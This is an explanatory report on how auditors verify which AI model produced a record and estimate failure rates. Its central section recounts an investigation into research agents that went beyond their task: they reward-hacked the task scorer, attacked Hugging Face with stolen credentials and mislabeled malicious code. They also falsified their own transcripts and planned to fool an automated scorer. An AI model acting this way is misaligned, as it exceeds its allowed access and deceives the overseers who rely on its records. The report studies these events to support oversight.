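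With about ten answers to each of 25 prompts, the test detected quantized versions of a model and watermarked versions, whose text carries a hidden statistical pattern, with a median probability of 77.4%. Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial offerings of Meta's Llama models in summer 2024, and 11 differed from the weights Meta had released.

Later work studied a harder, more realistic case, in which a provider may substitute a cheaper model for only some requests and an auditor who doesn't want to accuse honest providers has to tolerate many combinations of settings. *API-TAIL* calibrated an adapted version of the 2024 test to tolerate 16 to 19 such combinations and found that it had no power to detect a provider that swapped the model in 10% of 200 requests. The paper's own method scores each answer by how surprising it is under the claimed model's weights. It first finds the temperature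 that best fits the whole batch, which accounts for most differences in settings, and then counts the answers that remain unusually surprising.

This method detected 10% substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 test settings, with a false-alarm rate of at most 6.9% on 26 honest offerings. It failed completely in one setting, where the substitute was the previous release of the same model, served by the developer. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) tested a different method, which flagged 78% of full substitutions and 8% of small temperature changes. A flag from that method is therefore stronger evidence of a different model than of a small temperature change.

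All of these results describe the provider at the time of the test. As Zhang and colleagues point out, a service that passes today may switch models by the next request. To check a month-old billing log, the auditor would need samples from the day of the job. The method of Gao and colleagues allows for this, since either sample can come from an earlier date, but somebody must have collected repeated answers to fixed prompts at the time. The scoring in API-TAIL needs only one answer per prompt, so an auditor who has the claimed model's weights could in principle apply it to a few hundred stored answers. The result would still apply to the batch and not to the one answer in dispute.

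### Why the same input can give a different answer

An auditor with the weights could check a single answer by running the recorded input again and comparing the outputs. A mismatch would prove little, because even at temperature zero, the batch a request is processed in can change how the model's scores are rounded, and so which of two closely scored tokens it picks. With three significant digits, for example, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 still gives 1,000. But if the chip adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. Each token becomes part of the input for every later step, so one changed token may change the rest of the answer.

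Karvonen and colleagues cite a Thinking Machines Lab experiment in which 1,000 temperature-zero runs of one input on a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model gave 80 different outputs. Batch size can affect the output erratically. In *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), a smaller Qwen model answered a single copy of a prompt and batches of 8, 32 and 128 copies. Only the batch of 8 gave a different answer from the single copy, starting at the 58th token. The number format can also affect the output. In *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, Du and Khan (2026) ran models in two 16-bit formats on the same hardware, and between 49% and 100% of prompts gave different outputs, depending on the model and the test.

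Engineers can remove this variation by fixing the hardware, the software and the order of operations. *EigenAI* (2026) describes a service built this way, so a verifier can rerun a request and check whether the two outputs are equal. An auditor checking a log from an ordinary service needs a method that tolerates rounding differences.

### Recomputing the recorded tokens

Karvonen and colleagues developed such a method, called Token-DiFR. It relies on the way many serving programs sample. The program adds a random number g, multiplied by the temperature T, to each token's score z and picks the token with the highest total:

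v_i = z_i + T × g_i

The random numbers come from a seed, so anyone with the seed can generate them again. The check then has four steps:

1. The auditor feeds the recorded input and output through the claimed model as one text. The model computes scores for every position in a single pass, which is much faster than writing the answer again.
2. At each position, the auditor adds the random numbers from the recorded seed and finds the token the model would have picked.
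3. The auditor subtracts the recorded token's total from that of the model's pick. The gap is zero if they are the same token.
4. The auditor caps very large gaps, averages them over many tokens and compares the result with a threshold. Honest runs on different chips and software, made beforehand, show how large the average can get through rounding alone.

Suppose the log reads "all 48 tests passed", and the recomputed totals at the last position are 14.31 for "pass" and 14.29 for "passed". Rounding could easily cause this gap of 0.02. If the total for "passed" were 8.31, the gap would be 6, which rounding rarely produces. The auditor feeds in the recorded text at every position, so one changed token doesn't disrupt the rest of the comparison as it would in an ordinary rerun.

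In the researchers' tests, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly between honest runs, but a slightly altered model often matches on more than 95%, so the auditor needs a lot of text to tell them apart. The researchers compared batches of tokens from honest runs of a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model with batches from a version quantized to 4 bits. The quantized batch had the higher average gap 71% of the time with 10 tokens per batch, 98% with 100 and 99.9% with 300, where guessing would give 50%. An auditor couldn't detect such a change from the line "all 48 tests pass" alone, but might be able to from the full transcript of a coding job. Some changes were hard to detect even with 10,000 tokens, such as an increase in temperature from 1.0 to 1.1 when the honest runs came from a mix of chips.

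Without the seed, the auditor can only measure how probable the recorded tokens were under the claimed model. For some faults this test takes five to ten times as much text, and a dishonest provider can defeat it by adjusting the temperature of a cheaper model until the average probability matches. At temperature zero, sampling uses no random numbers, so the auditor doesn't need a seed.

A failed check also does not identify the cause. When Karvonen and colleagues checked five public providers of Llama 3.1 8B, three diverged from the reference model more than the others did. Two of these three used an older prompt format with an older system prompt, which probably explains much of the difference.

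### Fingerprints and proofs

A provider can make later checks easier by saving some of the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes before its output scores. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) compresses the 128 largest values in the last layer, which are less sensitive to rounding than small ones, into a 258-byte fingerprint for every 32 tokens. A verifier runs the recorded text through the claimed weights, recomputes the values and accepts the fingerprint if the differences stay within fixed limits. In the researchers' own tests on three models, this method detected every change of model, prompt or precision without a false alarm. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes a training project that used TOPLOC to check work done on computers its developers didn't control. Checking was up to 100 times faster than generating the text, and the developers could check a random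 sample because the operators didn't know which outputs it would include.

Karvonen and colleagues point out that a provider could write any text, feed it through the genuine model and save the resulting activations, and the fingerprint would pass. The fingerprint shows that the model processed the text without establishing that the model chose the words. Comparing seeded tokens does test the choice of words, and would probably also expose a sentence that a harness had inserted, since the model would rarely have picked those tokens with that seed.

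Both methods need the model's weights. For a closed model, only the developer or someone it trusts can do the recomputation, so an outside auditor again depends on the audited company. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) describes a cryptographic way around this. The provider first publishes a commitment to its weights, which fixes them without revealing them, and later proves that a computation used those weights. A verifier checked a proof for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model in 46 seconds without seeing the weights. But running the model in the required form and producing the proof took 13.9 hours, which is too slow for routine logging, and the proof covered only five of the 163 parts of the computation. Checking a sample of parts is more likely to catch a wholly different model, which would affect every part, than a change in one part.

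### Attested hardware

Some processors can run a program in a trusted execution environment, a protected area that the machine's owner can't read or change. The hardware computes a digest of the loaded software and signs it with a key that the manufacturer built in. This is called attestation. If the digest also covers the weights, and the program signs each output together with its input, an auditor can check the signatures years later without running the model. Cai and colleagues consider this approach promising because it slows the model less than cryptographic proofs do, although providers have to adopt it first.

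Ghanem and Al-Bander grade audit evidence by the strongest opponent it can withstand. If an outside party holds a log's digest, the log can be checked for changes made after that party received the digest. A record from an attested run also protects against earlier fabrication, because the operator can't pass off its own text as the program's output. This protection depends on the hardware being sound. The auditor also needs a reliable way to match each model's digest to its name, since the signature covers the digest and not the product name.

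### What a match proves

A successful recomputation or attestation ties a particular output to a particular model and input. It doesn't show that the input was accurate. When Dai and colleagues' dishonest harness sent the model a false report that failing tests had passed, a recomputation would have succeeded, because the model did receive that report. A match also doesn't show what the model would have written on another input, so an auditor who has confirmed that the named model wrote "all 48 tests pass" under a deadline still doesn't know what it would write without one.

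If nobody has the weights any more, the auditor cannot recompute the output and has nothing to match a stored fingerprint against. A signature from an attested run remains valid, as do the provider's copies and any reference samples collected in time. The auditor can also train a classifier on old outputs of known models. Cai and colleagues cite accuracies of about 98% for distinguishing different models and about 80% for distinguishing larger and smaller models of one series. Their own classifiers scored about 50% on original and quantized versions of the same model, no better than chance. Style may therefore help identify a model's family, but not the version that ran.

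### Registering a run in advance

Many of these gaps are easy to close, but only before a run. *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* (Ning, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) proposes a protocol for AI agents that do research. Before the run, the claimant registers the model, the information and tools it can use, its budget, and the rules for stopping and for selecting a result. In a formal audit, an independent authority would approve the plan and secure the records, and the provider's records would show whether the registered model had done the work.

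Registration also exposes missing runs. If an agent succeeds in one run out of ten, a company that runs it 20 times has an 88% chance of getting at least one success. The successful transcript could be genuine, complete and from the named model, yet give a false impression. Under the protocol, every audit counts once it starts, even if nobody finishes it, so an auditor can ask for the other 19 records.

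The protocol has not yet been tested against a dishonest participant. Ning and colleagues collected the records for their demonstrations themselves, relied on the model names the provider reported, and issued no formal certificates. A provider can also run something else under a registered name. For the billing agent, a stronger registration would include a digest of the weights, the system prompt and the sampling settings, and would require the harness to store the seed of every call. The company could then keep its weights private while letting a trusted party recompute any disputed line.

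## What transcripts showed about a model the investigators could not query

Re-querying a model always requires access to the model or its weights, as do most ways of confirming which model wrote a record. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) had neither for the model that carried out most of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, which they examined in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety. Their investigation is a hard test of how much an auditor can learn from records alone.

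On July 7, OpenAI began running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks. Each agent had to use one specified vulnerability in a program to retrieve a piece of data called a flag. ExploitGym's developers estimate that this is impossible for 30% to 40% of the programs. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from one another, but on July 8 some began leaving messages in a shared software repository. Within hours they had worked out how to compute the flags without solving the tasks. In their reasoning traces, the agents wrongly assumed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject such flags. About 1,200 agents had used the main message board by July 13, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, mostly to look for information about the scorer. Hugging Face locked them out on July 13 and disclosed the attack on July 16. OpenAI found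 evidence on July 20 that its own agents were responsible, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026).

### The material

About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an unreleased research model, and about 5% ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to the public. After the incident, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the research model, so the investigators couldn't replay its runs or ask it questions. OpenAI told them that its own researchers couldn't use the model either.

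The investigators spent six days at OpenAI, in three visits between July 29 and August 16. They worked mainly from a copy of the message board and a set of about 1,300 transcripts, each with the full reasoning trace of one agent. The copy had about 1.2 million entries, most of them fragments of files, which came to more than 70,000 messages and files when reassembled. The investigators also questioned nine OpenAI researchers. They could ask OpenAI for more data but couldn't search its systems themselves.

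The repository software stored whatever the agents posted, while OpenAI's logging produced the transcripts. An investigator could therefore use each source to look for gaps in the other. However, both were on systems that OpenAI ran, and the agents had tampered with some of those systems.

### Finding the missing transcripts

OpenAI supplied about 285 transcripts for the first two visits. It had chosen them by searching for signs of intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's internet domain. A selection like this favors the agents that broke in most visibly and can leave out those that organized the work or built the tools.

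To find out how much was missing, Wijk and colleagues drew 100 random messages from the board and searched the transcripts for the source of each. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and they traced only three of those. A more detailed search by OpenAI traced six. OpenAI then repeated the test with about 300 messages that clearly concerned the attack, traced 25% of them, and estimated that the transcripts the investigators had studied until then held roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

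For the third visit, OpenAI used a much simpler rule. It searched both models' ExploitGym transcripts from July 7 to July 13 for the address of the main message board and handed over every match. The search returned 1,196 transcripts, 1,074 from the research model and 122 from Sol. The investigators already had some of them. An outsider can say exactly what such a rule includes, and the rule doesn't depend on whether anyone thought an agent had done something wrong.

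The investigators then repeated the test with 100 new messages. An AI analyst traced 93 of them to the exact actions that wrote them. It traced another six only to an agent or a script the agent had left running, and it found no author for the remaining one. (The itemized table adds up to 101, so one of its counts must be off by one.) The investigators concluded that agents in their set accounted for well over 95% of the activity on the board, and that the transcripts contained a bit over 90% of it.

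A sample of 100 gives only estimates of these shares. With 99 authors found, the true share could be as low as about 94.5%, and with 93 actions found, it could be between 86% and 97%. Even 86% is far above the 30% in the earlier set.

Some of the missing activity had ordinary causes. Some transcripts ended before the agent stopped posting. The agents' containers also reset occasionally, which returned an agent to an earlier state and erased the latest part of its transcript. After one reset, an agent noted in its reasoning that there were messages it didn't remember sending. A separate estimate was that resets erased 3% to 4% of activity, which is consistent with the message test.

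The message test, like the completeness tests of financial auditors, can only find gaps that left a trace elsewhere, in this case a message on the board. OpenAI estimated that the main board held at least 95% of the unauthorized communication within the repository, which the investigators thought plausible but didn't examine closely. The investigators also saw agents exchange files through an outside service and datasets on Hugging Face.

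Records from two other organizations support the dates in the transcripts without relying on OpenAI's logging. Hugging Face counted 17,600 hacking actions between July 9 and July 13, according to Antena 3's *Politico*, a Romanian summary of Politico's reporting. The startup Parse found nearly a million shortened web links on the public internet that the agents had created in the same five days, according to DT Next's *How OpenAI’s Rogue AI Agents Tried to Trick a Robot Detector*. The links contained pieces of data that the agents combined to carry out parts of the attack, and they show that the agents also left a great deal of material outside the board.

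### Reconstructing the times

The transcripts gave approximate start and end times for each run but no times for single actions. Wijk and colleagues looked for points where an agent had seen the real time in a tool's output, and spread the steps between two such points evenly:

t = t₁ + (k / n) × (t₂ − t₁)

Here t₁ and t₂ are the known times, n is the number of steps between them, and k is the position of the step being timed. If an agent saw 10:00 and then 10:30, with 60 steps in between, the formula puts the 20th step at 10:10. The estimate is wrong when steps differ greatly in length. If the first step was a 20-minute computation and the rest were equally short, the 20th step happened at about 10:23.

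The investigators tested the method by removing known times one at a time and predicting them from their neighbors. Over about 139,000 predictions, the median error was 12 seconds, 99.8% were within five minutes, and the worst was about nine hours off. This test makes the method look more accurate than it is, because agents tended to see the time in clusters, so most predictions had a known time close by.

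In a second test, the investigators checked their times against exact times that they didn't have. They picked ten actions with a known time and ten in between whose times they had estimated, and OpenAI retrieved the exact times of all 20. The known times were right to within a few seconds and the estimates to within a few minutes.

The method can order events that happened hours apart. For example, an agent posted working Hugging Face credentials on the morning of July 10, and another agent first ran its own code on Hugging Face's servers on the afternoon of July 11. The method can't show which of two agents made a discovery first if the discoveries were minutes apart, and it is least reliable near the beginning and end of a run. One falsified tool call appeared to predate the message board, and the investigators think either its time or its classification was wrong.

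### Deleted entries and falsified tool calls

The investigators also searched the transcripts for agents that had changed the evidence. Some agents had tried to delete or edit messages on the board, but the investigators found none that succeeded. These transcripts came from runs that began by July 13, but OpenAI didn't copy the board until July 20. By July 19, agents had gained administrator rights over the computers that ran the repository, and the investigators had no transcripts of that break-in. They consider it unlikely that agents altered the board in any way that matters, partly because the agents had little to gain from it, but they can't rule it out. If someone outside the system had kept a digest of the board from July 13, comparing it with OpenAI's copy would have shown whether agents had altered the board.

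In at least 96 of the transcripts, or about 7%, the agent falsified part of its own transcript so that it showed something other than what the computer had done. One transcript shows a command that should have printed the word REAL, followed by the output SPOOFTEST. The agents were developing a way to fake a legitimate solution for the scorer they expected. The audited agents produced these false records unprompted, whereas Dai and colleagues had to build a dishonest harness to produce similar ones.

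The true number is probably higher than 96. The count came from a classifier, GPT-5.6 Sol with instructions to look for tampering, and the investigators know of several cases it missed, including one involving the agent that had started the message board. An earlier search for deception in general missed all of the falsified tool calls.

The only falsifications the investigators noticed were small, obvious tests. This is weak evidence that no larger ones exist, because subtle falsifications are harder to notice, and even careful readers in Dai and colleagues' experiments missed many alterations. The investigators' better argument is that if any agent had progressed from crude tests to tampering that erased its own traces, they would expect to see cases of intermediate severity, and they found none. They also saw no message on the board announcing such a success, although they didn't search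 thoroughly for one.

The known falsification technique also left its preparatory steps visible in the agent's transcript, so an auditor can find those steps and give less weight to everything after them. To establish which commands really ran, the auditor would need a separate log written by a system the agents couldn't reach. OpenAI attested that it had not redacted the transcripts, and the investigators noticed no sign that it had, but they had no independent copy to compare them with.

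### Analysts from the same model family

A million tokens is roughly 750,000 words, which take a person about 50 hours to read. Many of the 1,300 transcripts were several times longer than that, but even at an average of a million tokens, one person would need more than 30 working years to read them all. The investigators therefore had GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading. They estimate this used about $400,000 of API credits, which OpenAI provided free.

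The investigators ran twelve searches over the whole set, each for one kind of behavior, such as attacking Hugging Face, deceiving people or warning them. For every stretch of transcript, Sol listed the relevant passages, explained them and rated their importance from 1 to 5. Another AI analyst then read the top-rated passages and a random sample, sometimes went back to the transcripts, and wrote up its conclusions. The investigators read many messages and transcript passages themselves, but the analysts had picked out most of these. The write-ups ran to well over a thousand pages, and for three of the twelve searches the investigators did not have time to absorb much of the final analysis.

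The analysts made mistakes. One left a large amount of data out of a draft figure, and the investigators didn't notice for some time. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The search for agents that had considered alerting people returned ten passages, of which only three to six were genuine. Greenblatt described the analysts' output as "often missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand" in a post quoted in Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

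The investigators found signs of a consistent bias in the AI analysis, which is worse than scattered mistakes. In one run, an agent used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to a private Hugging Face project and described the code as temporary network diagnostics. The AI analyst's write-up didn't make clear that this was deception. The investigators had a second AI analyst review the case, and it suggested that the first had overstated the problem, because other agents on the message board had approved the submission. Wijk told reporters that the AI analysis was "very credulous", according to The Indian Express article *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*.

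Sol was also one of the two models that took part in the attack. Wijk and colleagues didn't notice it lying to them, but they weren't confident they would have noticed. Adding more analysts of the same kind doesn't help if they all interpret things the way the participants do. A second reading by another company's model would have been a partial test. So would a sample of transcripts labeled by hand, which would have shown how much each search missed. The investigators used only OpenAI's models and reported no miss rates.

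The bias casts the most doubt on the finding that agents rarely tried to hide from people, because a charitable reader will understate deception. The investigators also suspect that the analysts exaggerated how impressive and well coordinated the agents were. Claims that an agent posted a message or attacked a server are much easier to check against the raw text.

The investigators could not have completed the investigation in six days without AI analysts. They think a reasonable person with enough time would have avoided most of the analysts' errors. They say they are less sure of their account than they would be for an incident small enough for people to examine by hand.

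### Sequence, scale and coordination

The best supported findings are the order of events, the number of agents and their coordination, because these rest mainly on what the agents did and much less on how they explained it. A message that assigns a task is an act of coordination, whatever the sender's reasons. The investigators could also trace messages from the agents that wrote them to the agents that read them.

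Three hours after the first message, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages on the board. The next morning, the agent that had started the board handed its notes to another agent with the same task and a much larger budget. That second agent went on to send hundreds of assignments. Of 30 agents that the investigators picked at random, nine had received work that led back to it. With a sample of 30, the share among all agents could plausibly be anywhere from about 15% to 49%, but this is enough to rule out that only a handful were involved.

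Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% took part in the attack, some perhaps only briefly. That share and the total of 700 are approximate because they depend on a classifier. Hugging Face independently observed the attack, so the evidence that it happened doesn't depend on the classifier. Hugging Face reported cutting off access on July 13, and in transcripts from that day, agents find that their stolen credentials no longer work.

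The fuller set of transcripts also let the investigators correct a misreading. The board often mentioned "PHASEONE", which they first took for a stage in one of the agents' projects. On the third visit, they learned that it was an agent's name, usually the coordinator's. In the smaller set, they had seen the coordinator's work without knowing that a single agent was behind it.

Wijk and colleagues also state that the agents together reached goals that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached alone. They acknowledge that testing this causal claim would take further experiments, but an auditor can see that one part of it holds without running the model again. An agent stops running when it submits its answer, so it can't observe how the scorer treats that answer. Some agents left scripts behind that reported to the board after they had stopped, and the others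 learned part of the scoring command, which a lone agent couldn't have done under the rules of the test.

### Reasons found in the reasoning traces

Findings about motive have weaker support. An AI analyst read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined the attack during the hour when the most agents joined, and tagged the reasons each agent gave, sometimes more than one.

| Reason given for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
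|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of other agents' runs | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or division of labor | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The analyst judged that around 60 of the agents were mainly interested in the scorer, and roughly 30 in solutions or other agents' runs. These motives are hard to separate, because an agent might want to see other runs to learn how the scorer worked. The investigators had no time to check the analyst's tags carefully.

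The agents' conduct gives some support to the account in their traces, and fits it better than the common view in the press that they were after the answers. They could already compute the flag for any task, so stolen answers would have been of little use to them, while information about the scorer would have been valuable if the scorer worked as they assumed. This argument doesn't depend on what any agent wrote about its reasons during the attack. The transcripts don't show whether a reason in a trace determined what the agent did.

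The traces are better evidence of what information an agent had. Several agents wrote that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task and then continued. One wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." These passages show that the agents had formulated the objection before they acted. They don't show how common this was, because the investigators looked for it in only 10 to 30 transcripts from the earlier, selective set. One agent, by contrast, called the activity malicious and stayed out of it. Another vetoed a plan to email a dataset's owner because it would have been social engineering, although the same agent had found the stolen credentials.

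The searches found frequent reasoning about evading automated checks but only rare and weak reasoning about evading people. That finding comes from the analysts that had played down the mislabeled code at Hugging Face, and the mislabeling is evidence against it, since the most likely readers of such a description are the people who review code. The investigators add that the searches could have missed a few much clearer cases.

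Percentages of this kind also depend on the definition. Under a strict definition, at least 20% of the agents showed clear interest in tampering with their transcripts. About 50% met looser criteria that also covered some other ways of cheating the scorer. Outside readers can't check these judgments, because OpenAI allowed only 30 direct quotations from the reasoning traces. The investigators' private report to OpenAI had more than 100 quotations, and the public version paraphrases some of the rest.

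### Questions left open

The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR had called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents. METR's agreement with OpenAI left out three questions that METR had proposed: whether the incident was part of a broader pattern, whether the agents would have done worse under other circumstances, and how the behavior arose in training. OpenAI could have opened more of its records on the first question. To answer the second, someone would have to run the model under new conditions, such as giving it only solvable tasks or telling it that nobody would read the transcripts.

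According to Forlini's summary of OpenAI's report, 93% of the tasks discussed on the board were among the hardest 22%. This fits the explanation that impossible tasks led agents to look for ways to cheat. But agents with hard tasks may have run longer, which would have given them more time to find the board. Investigators would need new runs that give agents the same amount of time for easy and hard tasks to separate the two explanations.

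Outsiders would struggle to set up such runs even with another model. Forlini points out that OpenAI's report leaves out the exact prompt its researchers used, and Wijk and colleagues describe the instructions only in general terms.

The records also end too early to show how the attack would have turned out. At about 1:30 a.m. UTC on July 12, a large share of the agents stopped at once, including all eleven that an AI analyst had identified as the main coordinators of the attack. The investigators think some outside process stopped them, but they don't know which. They also can't tell what these agents would have submitted as their answers, or whether the plan to fool the scorer would have worked.

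The model's training is a plausible explanation for the behavior, but nobody has tested it. Metz and Stone write in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* that, according to OpenAI's report, the company trained the research model to be more persistent than many other models and to work more collaboratively with other agents. An OpenAI researcher told the investigators something similar. To show that this training caused the behavior, OpenAI would have to compare the model with a version trained differently.

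### Objections to the terms

Critics argue that OpenAI controlled too much of the investigation. The Indian Express objected that OpenAI dictated the terms, limited the scope to one week and let the researchers into its offices for only a few days. The period under review formally began on June 26, but the investigators saw only one transcript from before July 6 and relied on OpenAI's word that nothing critical was missing between those dates. Agents had been using unauthorized message boards in training since May, and broke further into OpenAI's own systems after July 13. An investigation limited to the days in the middle can't establish whether those days were exceptional.

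The time limit had another drawback, which was that it made the investigators depend heavily on AI analysts. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report, though the investigators state that it removed nothing important to their conclusions except in the places they marked. They also disclose that they knew a report could discourage companies from inviting outsiders after future incidents, and that this affected their judgment calls in drafting and editing. This is a reason to be cautious about the report's tone and emphasis, but less of a reason to doubt its counts.

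In their defense, the investigators say they took no payment and stand by their substantive claims. The original plan was for two days, and OpenAI invited them back twice. It answered their questions readily and shared over a thousand unredacted transcripts. On August 3 the investigators asked for a broader set of data, but OpenAI at first preferred to go ahead without it because collecting it would take too long. Four days later they submitted a draft stating that their transcripts covered only a minority of the activity. OpenAI confirmed this with its own larger test and then supplied the fuller set. The investigators consider the exercise an excellent precedent.

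This is a good answer to the objection about data, at least for July 7 to July 13, because the message test shows that the final set was close to complete. It doesn't answer the objection about scope, because checking one week's records can't reveal what happened in the weeks before and after.

OpenAI addressed part of the problem in November 2026, when it signed agreements with the assessors METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the access may include model checkpoints (versions of a model saved during training), source code and training data, depending on what each assessment needs. With checkpoints, assessors could run experiments that were impossible in August. Mother Jones objects that OpenAI can still withhold information from Apollo for security or intellectual property reasons, and chooses which of its staff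 Apollo may interview. Apollo may publish findings from those interviews only if OpenAI formally attests to them or Apollo can establish them independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

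## From recorded answers to a rate of behavior

Wijk and colleagues could count the agents that joined the attack on Hugging Face because they had nearly all the transcripts from that week. More often, an auditor has records of only some jobs and wants a rate that covers the rest too, such as "this agent misreports its test results in 2% of jobs". To estimate that rate, the auditor has to know which jobs it should cover, how the recorded jobs were selected, and how many of the recorded jobs are independent of one another.

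### The population and the selection rule

The population is the full set of cases that the rate describes. For the billing agent, it might be every repair job the company gave the agent in March. The selection rule determines which of those jobs reach the auditor.

Suppose the agent did 10,000 jobs and misreported its tests in 100 of them. Customers complained about 50 of those 100 jobs and 99 of the 9,900 honest ones. If the company hands over only the jobs with complaints, the auditor gets 149 transcripts, and the agent misreports its tests in 34% of them, though the true rate is 1%. Even if all 149 transcripts are genuine and complete, reading them more carefully won't correct the estimate. OpenAI chose its first set of transcripts for Wijk and colleagues by searching for signs of intrusion, so that set had the same weakness.

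Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) give a clear selection rule in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They sampled users' messages uniformly from about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations held between August 2025 and March 2026. They excluded temporary chats, employees' conversations, business accounts, the API, the coding agent Codex, conversations with attached files, and users who hadn't let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. Readers therefore know which population the rates describe, and that the rates don't cover coding agents or business customers.

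A measured rate also depends on the grader that decides which replies count as failures. Williams and colleagues used GPT-5 Thinking as the grader, and several of the behaviors they tracked occurred in fewer than 20 of every 100,000 replies. A grader that wrongly flagged just one harmless reply in 10,000 would produce a rate of 10 per 100,000 for a behavior that never occurs. The auditor therefore needs to know the grader's error rate, which usually means having people label a sample by hand.

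### No failures in 300 runs

Suppose an auditor has 300 records from a random sample of jobs, and none of them contains a failure. The true rate could still be above zero. If it is p, the chance that n independent runs are all clean is (1 − p)^n. The auditor looks for the value of p at which a clean file would be a 5% coincidence:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

For 300 runs, this gives 0.99%, so the auditor can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. The approximation 3/n is known as the rule of three. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, gives the exact number of runs without a failure needed for each bound: 29 for 10%, 299 for 1% and 2,995 for 0.1%. A bound ten times lower takes about ten times as many runs. One failure among the 300 would raise the bound to about 1.6%.

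The formula gives an upper limit, not an estimate, so 300 clean runs are compatible with a rate of 0.9% and with one in a million. It also assumes that the runs are independent and come from the conditions in which people will use the system.

Developers' published zeros often don't meet these assumptions. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined one early report of a zero or near-zero result from each of several developers. OpenAI's figure came from repeated attempts at a single task. Anthropic counted tasks, with 30 attempts at each. Google's report on Gemini counted a challenge as solved if at least one attempt succeeded, and the number of attempts varied from 5 to 30. An auditor can't use any of these counts as n in the formula. A "0%" without a denominator is even less informative, because it may be rounded down from, for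 example, 4 failures in 1,000. The paper picked one document per developer, so its examples don't show how common such reporting is.

### Repeats of the same prompt

The 300 runs might be 10 repeats of each of 30 prompts. Repeats of one prompt tend to turn out alike, because whatever makes the prompt easy or hard affects all ten. The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures this as the share of the total variance that comes from differences between prompts. It is 0 if repeats are no more alike than runs of different prompts, and 1 if all repeats of a prompt agree. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) explains the standard correction, which Leslie Kish published for surveys in 1965. It divides the number of runs by a "design effect":

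n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here m is the number of repeats per prompt. With 10 repeats and a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5, so the 300 runs give about as much information as 55 independent runs. The rule of three then gives a bound of 3/55, or about 5.5%, compared with 1% if all 300 runs were independent.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) describes this substitution as a first approximation and recommends a beta-binomial model, which gives each prompt its own failure rate. For the same 300 runs and the same correlation, that model gives a bound of about 3.4%, so 5.5% is cautious. If the ten repeats of each prompt always agreed, the auditor would effectively have 30 cases and a bound of 9.5%.

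A correlation of 0.5 between repeated runs is not extreme. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) measured values from 0.59 to 0.95 on a coding benchmark. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), models rated the same items ten times, and the ten ratings carried as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ratings. *GYROval* (2026) tests cultural values in language models with 225 short scenarios. It calculates that counting every repeated run as a separate case would have inflated the sample to 6,750 and made the standard errors about 5.5 times too small.

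An auditor can't measure the correlation from a file of 300 runs without a failure, because the outcomes don't vary. The figure has to come from other tests in which some runs failed, and those tests may not resemble this one.

Each additional repeat of a prompt helps less. No number of repeats can make one prompt worth more than 1/ρ independent runs, which is two if the correlation ρ is 0.5. At that correlation, the 30 prompts can't be worth more than 60 independent runs, so an auditor who wants a tighter bound needs more prompts. Prompts written from the same template can also be correlated, which reduces the value of adding prompts from a few templates. With 25 prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1 between them, 1,000 prompts are worth about 294 independent ones.

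Agents that communicate are a more extreme case. The 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face shared a message board, so their transcripts are closer to one case than to 700 for estimating how often a test like this one leads to an attack.

### Reweighting a log

A log may cover the right kinds of cases in the wrong proportions. Suppose it contains 900 English conversations, of which 1% are failures, and 100 French ones, of which 8% are failures. That is 9 + 8 = 17 failures in 1,000 records, or 1.7%. A company that expects equal numbers of English and French users needs the rate for that mix:

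r = Σ_g q_g × r_g = 0.5 × 1% + 0.5 × 8% = 4.5%

Here q_g is the share of group g among the target cases and r_g is that group's failure rate in the log. The auditor can get the same result by weighting each record by q_g / p_g, where p_g is the group's share of the log. Each English record then counts 0.5/0.9 = 0.56 times and each French one 0.5/0.1 = 5 times.

The new figure depends heavily on the French records. Eight failures in 100 are compatible with a true rate of roughly 4% to 15%, and that uncertainty alone means the rate for the even mix could be from about 2.5% to 8%.

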